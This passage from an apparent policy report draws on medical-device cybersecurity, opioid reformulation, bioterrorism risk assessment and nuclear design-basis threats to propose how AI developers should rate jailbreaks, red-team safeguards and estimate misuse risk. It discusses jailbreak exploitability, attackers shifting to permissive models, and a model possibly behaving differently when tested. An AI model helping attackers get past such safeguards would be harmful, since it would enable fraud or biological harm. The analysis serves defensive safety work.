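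A fix that carries its own risk creates a further problem. FDA says that a fix should not endanger patients more than the original weakness did. For the pacemakers, that meant comparing the update's 0.003 percent chance of causing complete failure with a weakness that only a skilled, nearby attacker could exploit. No scoring system can convert the chance of such an attack into a percentage. Exploitability is useful for ranking weaknesses against each other, but when the fix can hurt patients, somebody still has to guess how likely an attack is.

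### From advice to law

The 2016 guidance is advisory, so a manufacturer may use another method. Congress made some of the underlying duties compulsory in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. The section covers new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA reads "can connect" broadly, so even a USB port may be enough.

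The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and provide a list of the device's software components. It must issue updates on a regular, justified schedule, and as soon as possible when a critical weakness could cause an uncontrolled risk. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA reissued its guidance on these duties in February 2026 to match new quality-management rules, without adding technical requirements.

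Two parts of that guidance would suit AI developers. First, FDA expects a weakness to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so if a hired tester can break in before release, the manufacturer should assume that attackers will find it easier later. Second, the company must either plan for the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. A developer that gives its red team two weeks and reports the result as the model's level of protection has neither planned for the worst case nor justified a milder rating for the model's whole life.

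The other part concerns comparisons with older products. DePuy's hip reached patients through a chain of devices, each roughly equivalent to the last. For cybersecurity, FDA also considers threats that have appeared since the earlier device. In its example, FDA would probably refuse to clear nursing-station alarm software that lacked the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat, unless the company could show that the software was safe. By the same reasoning, an AI model with safeguards as good as its predecessor's could still fail review if attackers had improved since the earlier release.

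### Rating a jailbreak

The matrix transfers fairly easily to jailbreaks. Exploitability would depend on how much skill and time a jailbreak takes, how many kinds of dangerous request it unlocks, how widely people know about it, whether it works from an ordinary account, and how likely monitoring is to catch the user first. Exploitability is low if a specialist needs three weeks to extract one answer and tells only the developer, and very high if anyone can copy the jailbreak from a forum and use it for every question about biology.

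FDA's severity scale needs more work before it can be applied to jailbreaks. Its highest level is the death of a patient, and FDA's guidance does not count stolen data as patient harm. A scale for jailbreaks has to cover fraud and stolen records, and distinguish one death from 10,000. It must also take the model's ability into account. FDA observes that a weakness in a thermometer matters less than one in an insulin pump. Similarly, a jailbreak that is only embarrassing in a weak model could be catastrophic in one that gives expert help with pathogens, so a developer would have to rate old jailbreaks again with every release.

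FDA's requirement for a yes-or-no answer would be especially useful here. A developer that had to declare whether each known jailbreak was controlled, and explain why, could not keep selling a model indefinitely while describing its safeguards as improving.

### When the fix does not last

Before Abbott released the pacemaker firmware, an outside security firm verified that it addressed the weaknesses. A developer can block a particular jailbreak just as conclusively, but someone may find another wording that achieves the same thing. The rating of any single jailbreak then matters less than how quickly new ones appear.

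Suppose people find a new jailbreak ten days after each fix, on average, and the developer takes five days to notice and block it. The model is then open to misuse for 5 days in every 15, or a third of the time. Responding within one day would cut this to about 9 percent. Making jailbreaks four times harder to find, so that each takes 40 days, would cut it to about 11 percent. If the developer took the full 60 days that FDA allows, it would meet every deadline, but the model would be open to misuse 86 percent of the time.

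A criterion based on this share would work reasonably well for fraud, because a fraudster needs the model's help day after day. It would work badly for biological weapons, because somebody who wants one set of instructions can wait for the next gap, and no later fix will take the instructions back. For that kind of misuse, the developer would do better to measure how much effort it takes to find any working jailbreak and base the limit on that.

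The duty to tell users would also have to change. Patients who hear about a security flaw in their pacemaker can go to a clinic, but the potential victims of a jailbreak can do almost nothing to protect themselves, while attackers can use the information immediately. The 30-day notice should therefore go to a regulator and to other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. The details should become public only after a fix has held for some time.

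## Opana ER: a product withdrawn because people misused it

Opana ER was a prescription painkiller, not a medical device, but it is a clear example of a regulator removing a product because some people deliberately misused it. The drug worked for patients who swallowed it as directed, but other people snorted or injected it, and in 2017 FDA concluded that the benefits to patients might no longer outweigh the harm. Opioid misuse was common enough to appear in the records of poison centres, treatment clinics and hospitals, whereas FDA knew of no attacks on pacemakers.

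### A harder tablet

Opana ER was a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone. FDA approved it in 2006 for people with moderate to severe pain who needed medicine around the clock. Its maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, later developed a tablet that was harder to crush and turned to gel in liquid. FDA approved the new version in December 2011, and it replaced the original early in 2012 (Fields, 2017, *Regulatory History of Opana ER*, FDA staff presentations).

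FDA would not let Endo label the tablet abuse-deterrent, because the company's studies did not support the claim. Endo also asked FDA to rule that the original version had left the market for safety reasons, which would have forced competitors' generic copies off sale. FDA found too little evidence that the original was riskier, so the copies stayed on the market.

The new tablet made snorting less attractive. In one trial, 38 recreational opioid users rated how much they liked each drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Plain oxymorphone powder scored 88 on average and powder from the new tablet scored 70. But people could still inject the drug, and they had already shifted toward injecting it by 2017, when an FDA pharmacologist said the laboratory findings might predict such a shift.

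### From snorting to injecting

Calls to American poison centres show the change. The yearly averages allow for the different lengths of the two periods:

| Calls about abuse of Opana ER | 2010–2011 | Mid-2013 to mid-2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 290 (145 a year) | 190 (63 a year) |
| Snorting or inhaling | 98 (49 a year) | 39 (13 a year) |
| Injecting | 19 (about 10 a year) | 53 (about 18 a year) |

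Total calls fell after the new tablet came out, probably in part because of lower sales, but calls about injecting, the more dangerous practice, nearly doubled. The total alone would make the tablet look like a success. About a fifth of the calls did not record how the person took the drug.

Other data showed a similar pattern. Among people entering addiction treatment who had recently abused Opana ER, the share who injected it rose from 17 to 38 percent. A separate network of assessment centres also found a shift from snorting to injecting that did not appear with comparable opioids. The sites in the network had changed a lot, with New Mexico going from 131 to 17, but the shift also appeared at the 53 sites that took part throughout.

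FDA's epidemiologists thought there was compelling evidence that the new tablet had moved users from snorting to injecting. They were less sure that it had increased injecting overall. Injection had begun to rise before 2012, and a few areas, especially in Appalachia, accounted for much of the increase. In the assessment centres, people also injected generic slow-release oxymorphone at about the same rate as the new tablet, relative to sales. So the drug itself, rather than the tablet's formulation, may explain much of the injecting.

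### HIV in Scott County

In January 2015, Indiana health officials began investigating 11 HIV infections in a rural county that normally had fewer than five a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that they had diagnosed 135 by 21 April. Most were in one community, among people who shared syringes to inject oxymorphone. *Harm reduction in the USA* puts the year's total in Scott County at 181, or about one in 130 of its 23,744 residents.

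The tablet was only one cause of the outbreak. *Harm reduction in the USA* notes that at the time, Indiana law banned syringe exchanges, which supply clean needles. With clean needles, the same amount of injecting would probably have spread much less HIV. In 2017, FDA staff still listed it as an open question whether the new Opana ER carried a higher risk of infection than other oxymorphone products.

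The safeguard also injured people directly. By mid-2016, FDA had 59 reports of people who injected Opana ER and developed thrombotic microangiopathy, a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels and can damage organs. When FDA scientists gave guinea pigs only the tablet's inactive ingredients, the animals suffered blood and kidney damage that increased with the dose. The main cause was a polymer that Endo had used to make the tablet harder to abuse. FDA staff could not explain why the disorder had not appeared in Scott County, or why it was rare with other opioids that contained the polymer.

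### The vote and the withdrawal

In March 2017 FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of the reformulated drug no longer outweighed its risks, but they disagreed about what FDA should do. Endo said a number of members preferred to keep the drug on sale, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Endo Releases Statement on FDA Advisory Committees' Vote Related to OPANA® ER*. Pink Sheet's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* describes members as split between removing the drug and strictly limiting its prescribing. Some members also wanted FDA to prioritize deterring injection over deterring other kinds of abuse, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say*.

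On 8 June 2017, FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse (FDA, 2017). FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency would act when an opioid's risks exceeded its benefits, counting misuse as well as the effects on the intended patients. Endo agreed on 6 July (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

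FDA did not argue that Opana ER had stopped relieving pain. Patients who had used it properly lost it because other people misused it. That loss matters, but slow-release oxymorphone of all brands made up only 5 percent of the market for long-acting opioids in 2015, so most patients had alternatives. People who injected Opana ER could also switch to other products, including the generic copies still on sale in March 2017, and FDA gave no estimate in its announcement of how many would.

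### OxyContin and heroin

The best evidence on what people do next comes from OxyContin, a much more popular slow-release opioid. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original with a tablet that was hard to crush or dissolve. Survey reports of misuse fell by about 40 percent over the next four years.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the tablet changed in 2010. The share of people misusing it each year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island, so the new tablet should have had a larger effect in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until 2010, then rose fastest where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

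For every additional percentage point of earlier misuse in a state, misuse fell by a further 0.8 points and there were 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 extra deaths per 100,000 for each point that the new tablet reduced misuse. A full percentage point is a very large difference in earlier misuse between states. A more typical difference meant about 0.6 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1 death per 100,000 before the change.

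The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the new OxyContin tablet, so the tablet would account for as much as 80 percent of the increase. They got this figure by extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists. They found no reduction in total overdose deaths, though that estimate was imprecise.

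Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data and a statistical test to find when trends changed. They found that prescriptions of oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths started climbing in September. They then sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received and how common heroin deaths had been. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids kept growing as fast as before in states where both were high, but grew more slowly in the other states.

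Researchers concluded that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. At the national level, they could not rule out one-for-one replacement, but that does not prove it happened.

Their rough figures for the risk of death show how a safeguard can backfire. About 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. If 100,000 people gave up painkillers, 150 fewer would die each year, but if 30,000 of them took up heroin, 150 of those would die instead. In a small survey of people in addiction treatment that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had chosen heroin, or about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. The share among all misusers was probably lower, since people in treatment are probably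 heavier users than most.

### Was the new tablet really to blame?

Some researchers doubt that the new tablet mattered so much. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence mixed and cites research that dates the move to heroin before 2010. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* emphasises supply, citing an estimate that the inflation-adjusted price of a gram of pure heroin fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008.

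Cheap heroin gave people something to switch to, but its price had been falling for 15 years, which does not explain a sudden change in September 2010. Alpert and colleagues also found that changes in heroin prices were unrelated to a state's earlier OxyContin misuse.

Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to visitors from many states, is a more serious rival explanation because it came at about the same time. Evans and colleagues estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that relied on those clinics. Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they excluded Florida. The new tablet very probably caused a large part of the rise in heroin deaths, even if 80 percent is too high.

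*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. States with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, and their overall overdose rates rose. Many people had expected the long-term effects to be better, because fewer people would start misusing OxyContin. However, the longer the period, the harder it is to separate the tablet's effects from other changes in the drug market.

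### Counting people who are not patients

A week after Endo agreed to withdraw Opana ER, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), which FDA had commissioned. The National Academies proposed that FDA, when making decisions about opioids, consider the effects on patients' households and the wider public as well as on patients. These would include effects on children who find a parent's tablets, people who buy them illegally, and users who move to heroin. In June 2019, FDA said in draft guidance that its benefit-risk assessments of opioids would consider misuse and accidental exposure among people other than the patient.

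The Opana ER case also affected later products. Pink Sheet reports that an FDA panel rejected Remoxy, another opioid, over concerns about injection, and that the head of the company developing it accused the agency of moving the goalposts. Such complaints deserve some sympathy, because a company can test how hard a tablet is to crush but has much more difficulty proving in advance what people will do when they cannot crush it.

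### Judging a model's safeguards by what attackers do next

An AI developer that reports how many dangerous requests its model refuses is doing something like counting the fall in snorting. The figure is useful, but it omits people who find a more dangerous method or move to another product. A better measure is the total harm after attackers have adapted. If a share d of the people a safeguard stops go elsewhere, and each then does r times as much harm as before, the fraction of the original harm that the safeguard prevents is

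1 − d × r.

For painkillers and heroin, r was about 3.3, so the benefit would disappear if 30 percent of people misusing the painkillers switched to heroin. For AI, r will often be below 1, because an attacker shut out of the best model has to use a weaker one. If 80 percent of attackers switched to a model that helped them half as much, the safeguard would still prevent 60 percent of the harm.

But r can exceed 1 if the other product keeps no records, because an attacker the first developer would have caught can continue unnoticed. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, the platform's operator began sending biology questions to more permissive models. A safeguard can also push legitimate users away. If a strict filter drives a hospital's security staff to a worse tool, the hospital becomes easier to attack, even though a count of refusals would make the filter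 look successful.

The OxyContin studies don't give developers an excuse for weak safeguards, even though attackers can switch to a competitor's model. Growth in combined deaths slowed in states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin, so a safeguard does more good when substitutes are scarce. For an AI developer, substitutes are scarce when its model is well ahead of the others. Alpert and colleagues also suggest that measures covering a drug and its substitutes together may work better than restricting one product. Several AI developers could likewise adopt the same safeguard at once, although downloadable models would remain available.

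Before release, a developer could give testers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, let them use any product on the market, and compare how many finish the task with and without the new safeguard. Most red-teaming measures only whether testers can get past one model's defences, so it cannot detect displacement to other products.

After release, researchers could study fraud much as economists studied opioids, by tightening a safeguard in some countries first and comparing reported losses. Monthly death counts could show a change so quickly because heroin killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2014. An AI-assisted epidemic would provide no such series of counts, so a developer would have to estimate d and r before release.

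## Bioterrorism estimates and the design basis threat

Governments planning for bioterrorism also have almost no past attacks to count, so in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how likely each kind of attack was. Nuclear security regulators instead describe an attacker and require the operator of a power station to show that it could stop an attacker of that kind.

### An event tree full of judgments

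In April 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) describe the first assessment in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. A contractor ranked 28 pathogens by risk using an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from a group's decision to attack through to the final consequences. Dozens of experts judged the probability of events in the tree, such as the group choosing a certain pathogen or managing to acquire it. Computer models then estimated the casualties.

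In an invented path through such a tree, a group has a 5 percent chance of attempting an attack this year, a 10 percent chance of picking one particular pathogen, a 20 percent chance of obtaining it, and a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The product is 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, this path adds three expected deaths a year.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Some disease models needed figures that nobody had measured. The review committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk and concluded that the department should not build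 later assessments on it or extend it to chemical and nuclear terrorism.

The committee also objected that the experts had given probabilities for terrorists' decisions as if they were predicting earthquakes. Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate this with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts using this method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and multiplying them would have made the attack look insignificant. The illustration is slightly unfair, because a small probability of thousands of deaths can still matter. But al-Qaeda looked for a combination of target and weapon that would work, and experts who judge each choice separately can easily underrate the combinations a competent group would prefer.

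### When the attacker moves

Suppose a group is planning one attack, on either a railway station or a sports arena. A successful attack on either would kill 1,000 people. The chance of success is 50 percent at the station and 40 percent at the arena, and experts think there is an 80 percent chance that the group will choose the station. The government can spend its whole budget on the station, cutting the chance of success there to 10 percent, or split it between the two sites, cutting the chance at each to 25 percent.

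| Plan | Expected deaths if the experts' 80 percent stays fixed | Expected deaths if the group picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| No new security | 480 | 500 |
| Everything on the station | 160 | 400 |
| Money divided | 250 | 250 |

Dividing the money would save 250 lives. Spending it all on the station would save only 100, because a group that sees the new security will go to the arena, where nothing has changed. That plan appears to save 320 only if the probabilities are treated as fixed. The experts' 80 percent may have been a good estimate when they gave it, but the government's response made it wrong.

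Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, develop this criticism. Gerald Brown had served on the review committee. Their target is the formula

risk = chance of attack × chance that the attack succeeds × consequences.

An attacker who learns how the defender ranks possible attacks may avoid those at the top because the defender will be ready for them, which makes the ranking self-defeating. The ranking can also be self-fulfilling if an attacker trusts the defender's experts and chooses the attack they rank as most likely to succeed. Patient attackers are also more likely to succeed because they wait for a good moment.

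Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. Without new defences, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. A defender who expects plan B can spend everything on defending against it and save 900,000 lives if B succeeds, or protect against both plans and save 800,000 whichever one succeeds. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

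Brown and Cox's own numbers contradict their further claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker may then give up. Research lowers the chance of an attempt from 100 to 72 percent, but it also raises the success rate of attempts from 60 to 100 percent, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent. An AI model that only tells people which plans are hopeless could therefore still make a successful attack more likely.

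Past records can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent a history of two kinds of attack:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |
| Elite attackers | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

B is easier for both groups, and A looks more successful only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the first row will strengthen the defences against A. If this drove everyone to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. An AI developer could make the same mistake by ranking kinds of misuse by how often the attempts in its logs succeed.

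### The case for estimating anyway

The Department of Homeland Security replied to the review that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Ezell and colleagues defended the method itself in 2010, arguing that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a machine, depends on what the analyst knows. Supporters also point out that intelligence agencies watch terrorists continually, so their analysts have real evidence to offer.

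In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox report Ezell's complaint that they had "repackaged" limitations his own team had already described. They reply that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

The review committee proposed three kinds of model instead. The first is a decision tree in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims. The second has three stages: the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the best remaining attack, and the government responds with what it has bought. The third is a game between the two sides in which the consequences vary at random. In all three, the analyst enters the attacker's aims and options, and the model calculates which attack the attacker would choose.

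Brown and Cox prefer robust planning. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the available evidence, finds the worst expected loss under each plan, and chooses the plan for which that loss is smallest. In the example, the defender would divide the money between the station and the arena. A simpler method is to rank scenarios by the damage a capable attacker could do, without estimating how likely each one is.

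These methods are better than the event tree for deciding where to put defences, but it is hard to estimate total risk with them. A game model that assumes an attack will happen can't be used to estimate whether to expect one every year or every century, and its users still have to guess what the attacker wants. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model needs at least a rough idea of how many people will try to misuse it, so researchers still try to forecast AI-enabled biological attacks.

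### Specifying the attacker

The design basis threat is a description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. It has been in the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write one. The process in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) runs roughly as follows:

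1. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators collect what they know about possible attackers, including their motives, numbers, funding, skills and chances of inside help.
2. They set aside those who lack the ability or the motive to cause unacceptable harm. The IAEA advises caution on both grounds, for example before dismissing a highly capable group only because it seems to lack a motive.
3. They combine the rest into a few realistic types, since an attacker with every worst trait at once may not exist.
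4. The government adjusts the result for policy reasons. Caution about poor intelligence usually makes the specified attacker stronger, while concern about cost may make it weaker.
5. The regulator gives the specification to operators, who work out possible attacks, design their security and submit a plan for the regulator to evaluate.

During the second step, the agencies must ignore the security a site already has. Otherwise they might leave out an attacker because existing defences would stop it, and the operator could then remove those defences as unnecessary. This requirement resembles HSE's rule against using ALARP to justify removing existing protection. The IAEA suggests reviewing the specification regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if the threat changes.

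The operator has a definite task, and the regulator can check whether the operator has done it. Nobody in this process has to estimate how likely an attack is in a given year.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires operators to defend against no more than the largest threat against which a private security force can "reasonably be expected to defend". Private guards cannot legally use many military weapons, for instance, so the Commission thought it unreasonable to specify an attacker whom only an army could stop. An older rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), had already excused operators from designing against attacks by the country's enemies. It arose from concern that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

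The Commission strengthened the specification in 2003, after the September 11 attacks. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the process generally logical. It also found that the Commission's staff had dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly to the cost. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The commissioners then left out two weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use. They had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable because they wanted to keep their discretion.

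In 2007 the Commission denied that cost had defined the threat, and said the law did not allow it to consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate. The IAEA is more open about the trade-off. A design basis threat contains an acceptance criterion even if nobody calls it one, because setting one means accepting that the operator alone may not stop a stronger attacker. GAO was right to criticise the lack of explicit criteria, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission left out an attacker because the threat was implausible or because the defence was expensive.

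### Mock attacks

The Commission tests sites with staged assaults. Lyman (2026), a critic of the Commission at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts the history of these tests in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. By 1998, 57 plants had been tested and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though they had security plans on paper and their owners had strengthened security beforehand. In recent years, about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed each year.

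Exercises can also make defenders look more capable than they are. GAO watched one in which a lapse in secrecy may have given the guards advance knowledge of the attack.

In April 2026 the Commission decided that operators would run the exercises by 2028, with its inspectors observing. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the Commission will still choose the target but will stop labelling results as effective or ineffective. Jeremy Groom, a senior Commission official, argues that operators will make the exercises more realistic because they know their sites best, and that both sides learn more when they aren't worrying about who won. Lyman objects that operators will be able to tilt the exercises in their favour. Groom's point about learning is fair, but nobody could have shown that the failure rate fell from 47 percent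 to below 10 without recorded results.

Another proposed change, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let a plant skip many physical security rules if it showed that its design would prevent the specified attacker from causing a serious release of radiation, even if no guards or operators responded. Similarly, an AI developer might need less monitoring if it had removed so much dangerous knowledge from a model that no jailbreak could recover it.

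### What a misuse specification would contain

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. Developers' statements about whom their safeguards should stop are usually less specific than a design basis threat. Anthropic's policy names some kinds of attacker, and the companies that added safeguards in 2025 had novices in mind. "Novice" describes an attacker's skill but not how long they will keep trying, how much money they have, how many accounts they can open or whether a more skilled friend will help.

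A fuller specification might describe three people with undergraduate training in biology, $20,000, six months and 50 accounts, who can use any jailbreak available online but have no accomplice inside the company. The developer would have to show that such a group could not get a defined level of dangerous help from the model, and outside testers with the same resources would then try to get it. The specification would limit how much effort the attackers can make, which a rating of individual jailbreaks does not do.

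One successful defence would prove little. Even if ten independent teams all failed, the true chance of a team succeeding could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If thirty teams failed, that upper limit would be about 10 percent. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise when the model or its safeguards changed.

The comparison with nuclear sites fails in two ways. An armed group that fails at a power station is unlikely to get another chance, whereas someone whose jailbreak fails can rephrase the request a minute later, so the specification has to cover a whole campaign of attempts. Skill also spreads much more easily, because a novice can copy an expert's jailbreak from a forum, while an amateur can't acquire a commando unit's abilities that way. A safeguard that stops novices but not experts may therefore stop working against novices within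 a few weeks. The specification should assume that the novice has access to whatever experts have published or are likely to publish soon.

### Who should write it, and who handles the rest

A developer that writes its own specification can choose an attacker its safeguards already stop. A government has less reason to do so, and it has intelligence about groups developers have never heard of. But developers know more about how people misuse their models and can say what a given level of protection would cost. The nuclear arrangement suggests a sensible division of work. Government analysts would first describe the plausible attackers, using evidence from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute could do this analysis. Officials accountable to the public would then decide which of those attackers a company must stop, and record their reasons.

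The public version of the specification would have to be general, because attackers who knew that the safeguards had to withstand an attack from 50 accounts would open 60. A power station is regulated by one country, but a model may have users in a hundred, so several governments would need to agree on a specification or accept one another's.

Attackers stronger than the design basis threat are a harder problem. In nuclear security, the IAEA makes them mainly the state's responsibility, though the operator must still help. The US Commission draws no sharp boundary between the state's role and the operator's, and expects guards to keep resisting a force too strong for them while police and federal agencies respond. An assault on a power station is also hard to miss, whereas a skilled group may get past a model's safeguards unnoticed, and there is no equivalent of sending in soldiers once the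 model has given its answer.

The state would have to act elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials, watching for unusual outbreaks of disease and helping hospitals repair their software. This fits Brown and Cox's advice to invest in resilience, because such measures help whichever attack comes. Developers would still have to report suspicious users and make misuse as difficult as they could.

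Copying the 1967 exemption for enemies of the state would be a mistake. State-linked groups already use commercial AI models in cyberattacks, so the exemption would leave out some of the most capable people known to be misusing the models. If a government concludes that a model could help such a group cause a catastrophe, that the developer cannot prevent this and that the state has no other defence, then nobody is protecting against attackers who exceed the design basis threat. The government should then treat the release as an unacceptable risk, or require the developer to limit the dangerous abilities to users it has vetted.

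## Estimates of AI misuse put to the ALARP test

Nuclear regulators who use a design basis threat don't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, but an ALARP calculation needs such an estimate. Since 2024, researchers have proposed numerical limits for AI misuse and published estimates to compare with them. The estimates are rough, but good enough to try the calculation and see where it fails.

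### Limits on risk behind limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues explain how a limit on risk could help a company set its capability thresholds. The company first states the most risk it would tolerate, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It then traces how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The same analysis helps the company choose safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down.

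They would also let a risk estimate directly influence a release decision, but not determine it alone. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They are cautious because AI risk estimates are still unreliable.

Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to conclude afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a company that can't move the limit may be tempted to understate the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

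In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed turning a company's risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection against it. In an invented example, once a model scores above 60 percent on a hacking test, its safeguards must stop 99 percent of a standard set of attacks. An engineer can check both numbers without redoing the risk estimate. But if that estimate was wrong, the company can meet every requirement and still run more risk than it meant to accept.

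### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start with a measurable quantity, the time people take to get past the safeguards. They describe an imaginary developer whose model could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue that the model adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm, T.

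The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled as the hours pass.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, because that would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
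4. The developer combines the results into a curve of effort against help obtained.
5. An "uplift model" combines this curve with estimates of how long novices will persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without its model.

The last step is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and that getting past the safeguards takes three months:

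| Time a novice will spend | Novices | Chance of success without the model | With the model and no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 9 | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 24 months | 1 | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.029 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The model adds 0.34 successes a year without safeguards and 0.15 with them. The safeguards stop everyone who gives up after a month but hardly affect the one person willing to spend two years. A developer that reported only the share of people stopped could report 90 percent, although more than 40 percent of the added risk remains.

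After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. The developer updates its risk estimate with the results and must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes T. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, as a placeholder, so the developer must also show that the risk would stay below T for a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. For rare catastrophes, this kind of monitoring is much more useful than counting attacks.

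The argument still depends on large assumptions. The red team must be at least as capable as the novices it represents, the test requests must resemble real ones, and the model must not behave differently because it is being tested. The developer also has to show that experts and organised groups gain nothing dangerous from the model. Clymer and colleagues leave the size of T to whoever uses the method.

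### What experts expect

The largest survey on AI and epidemics comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

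| Situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
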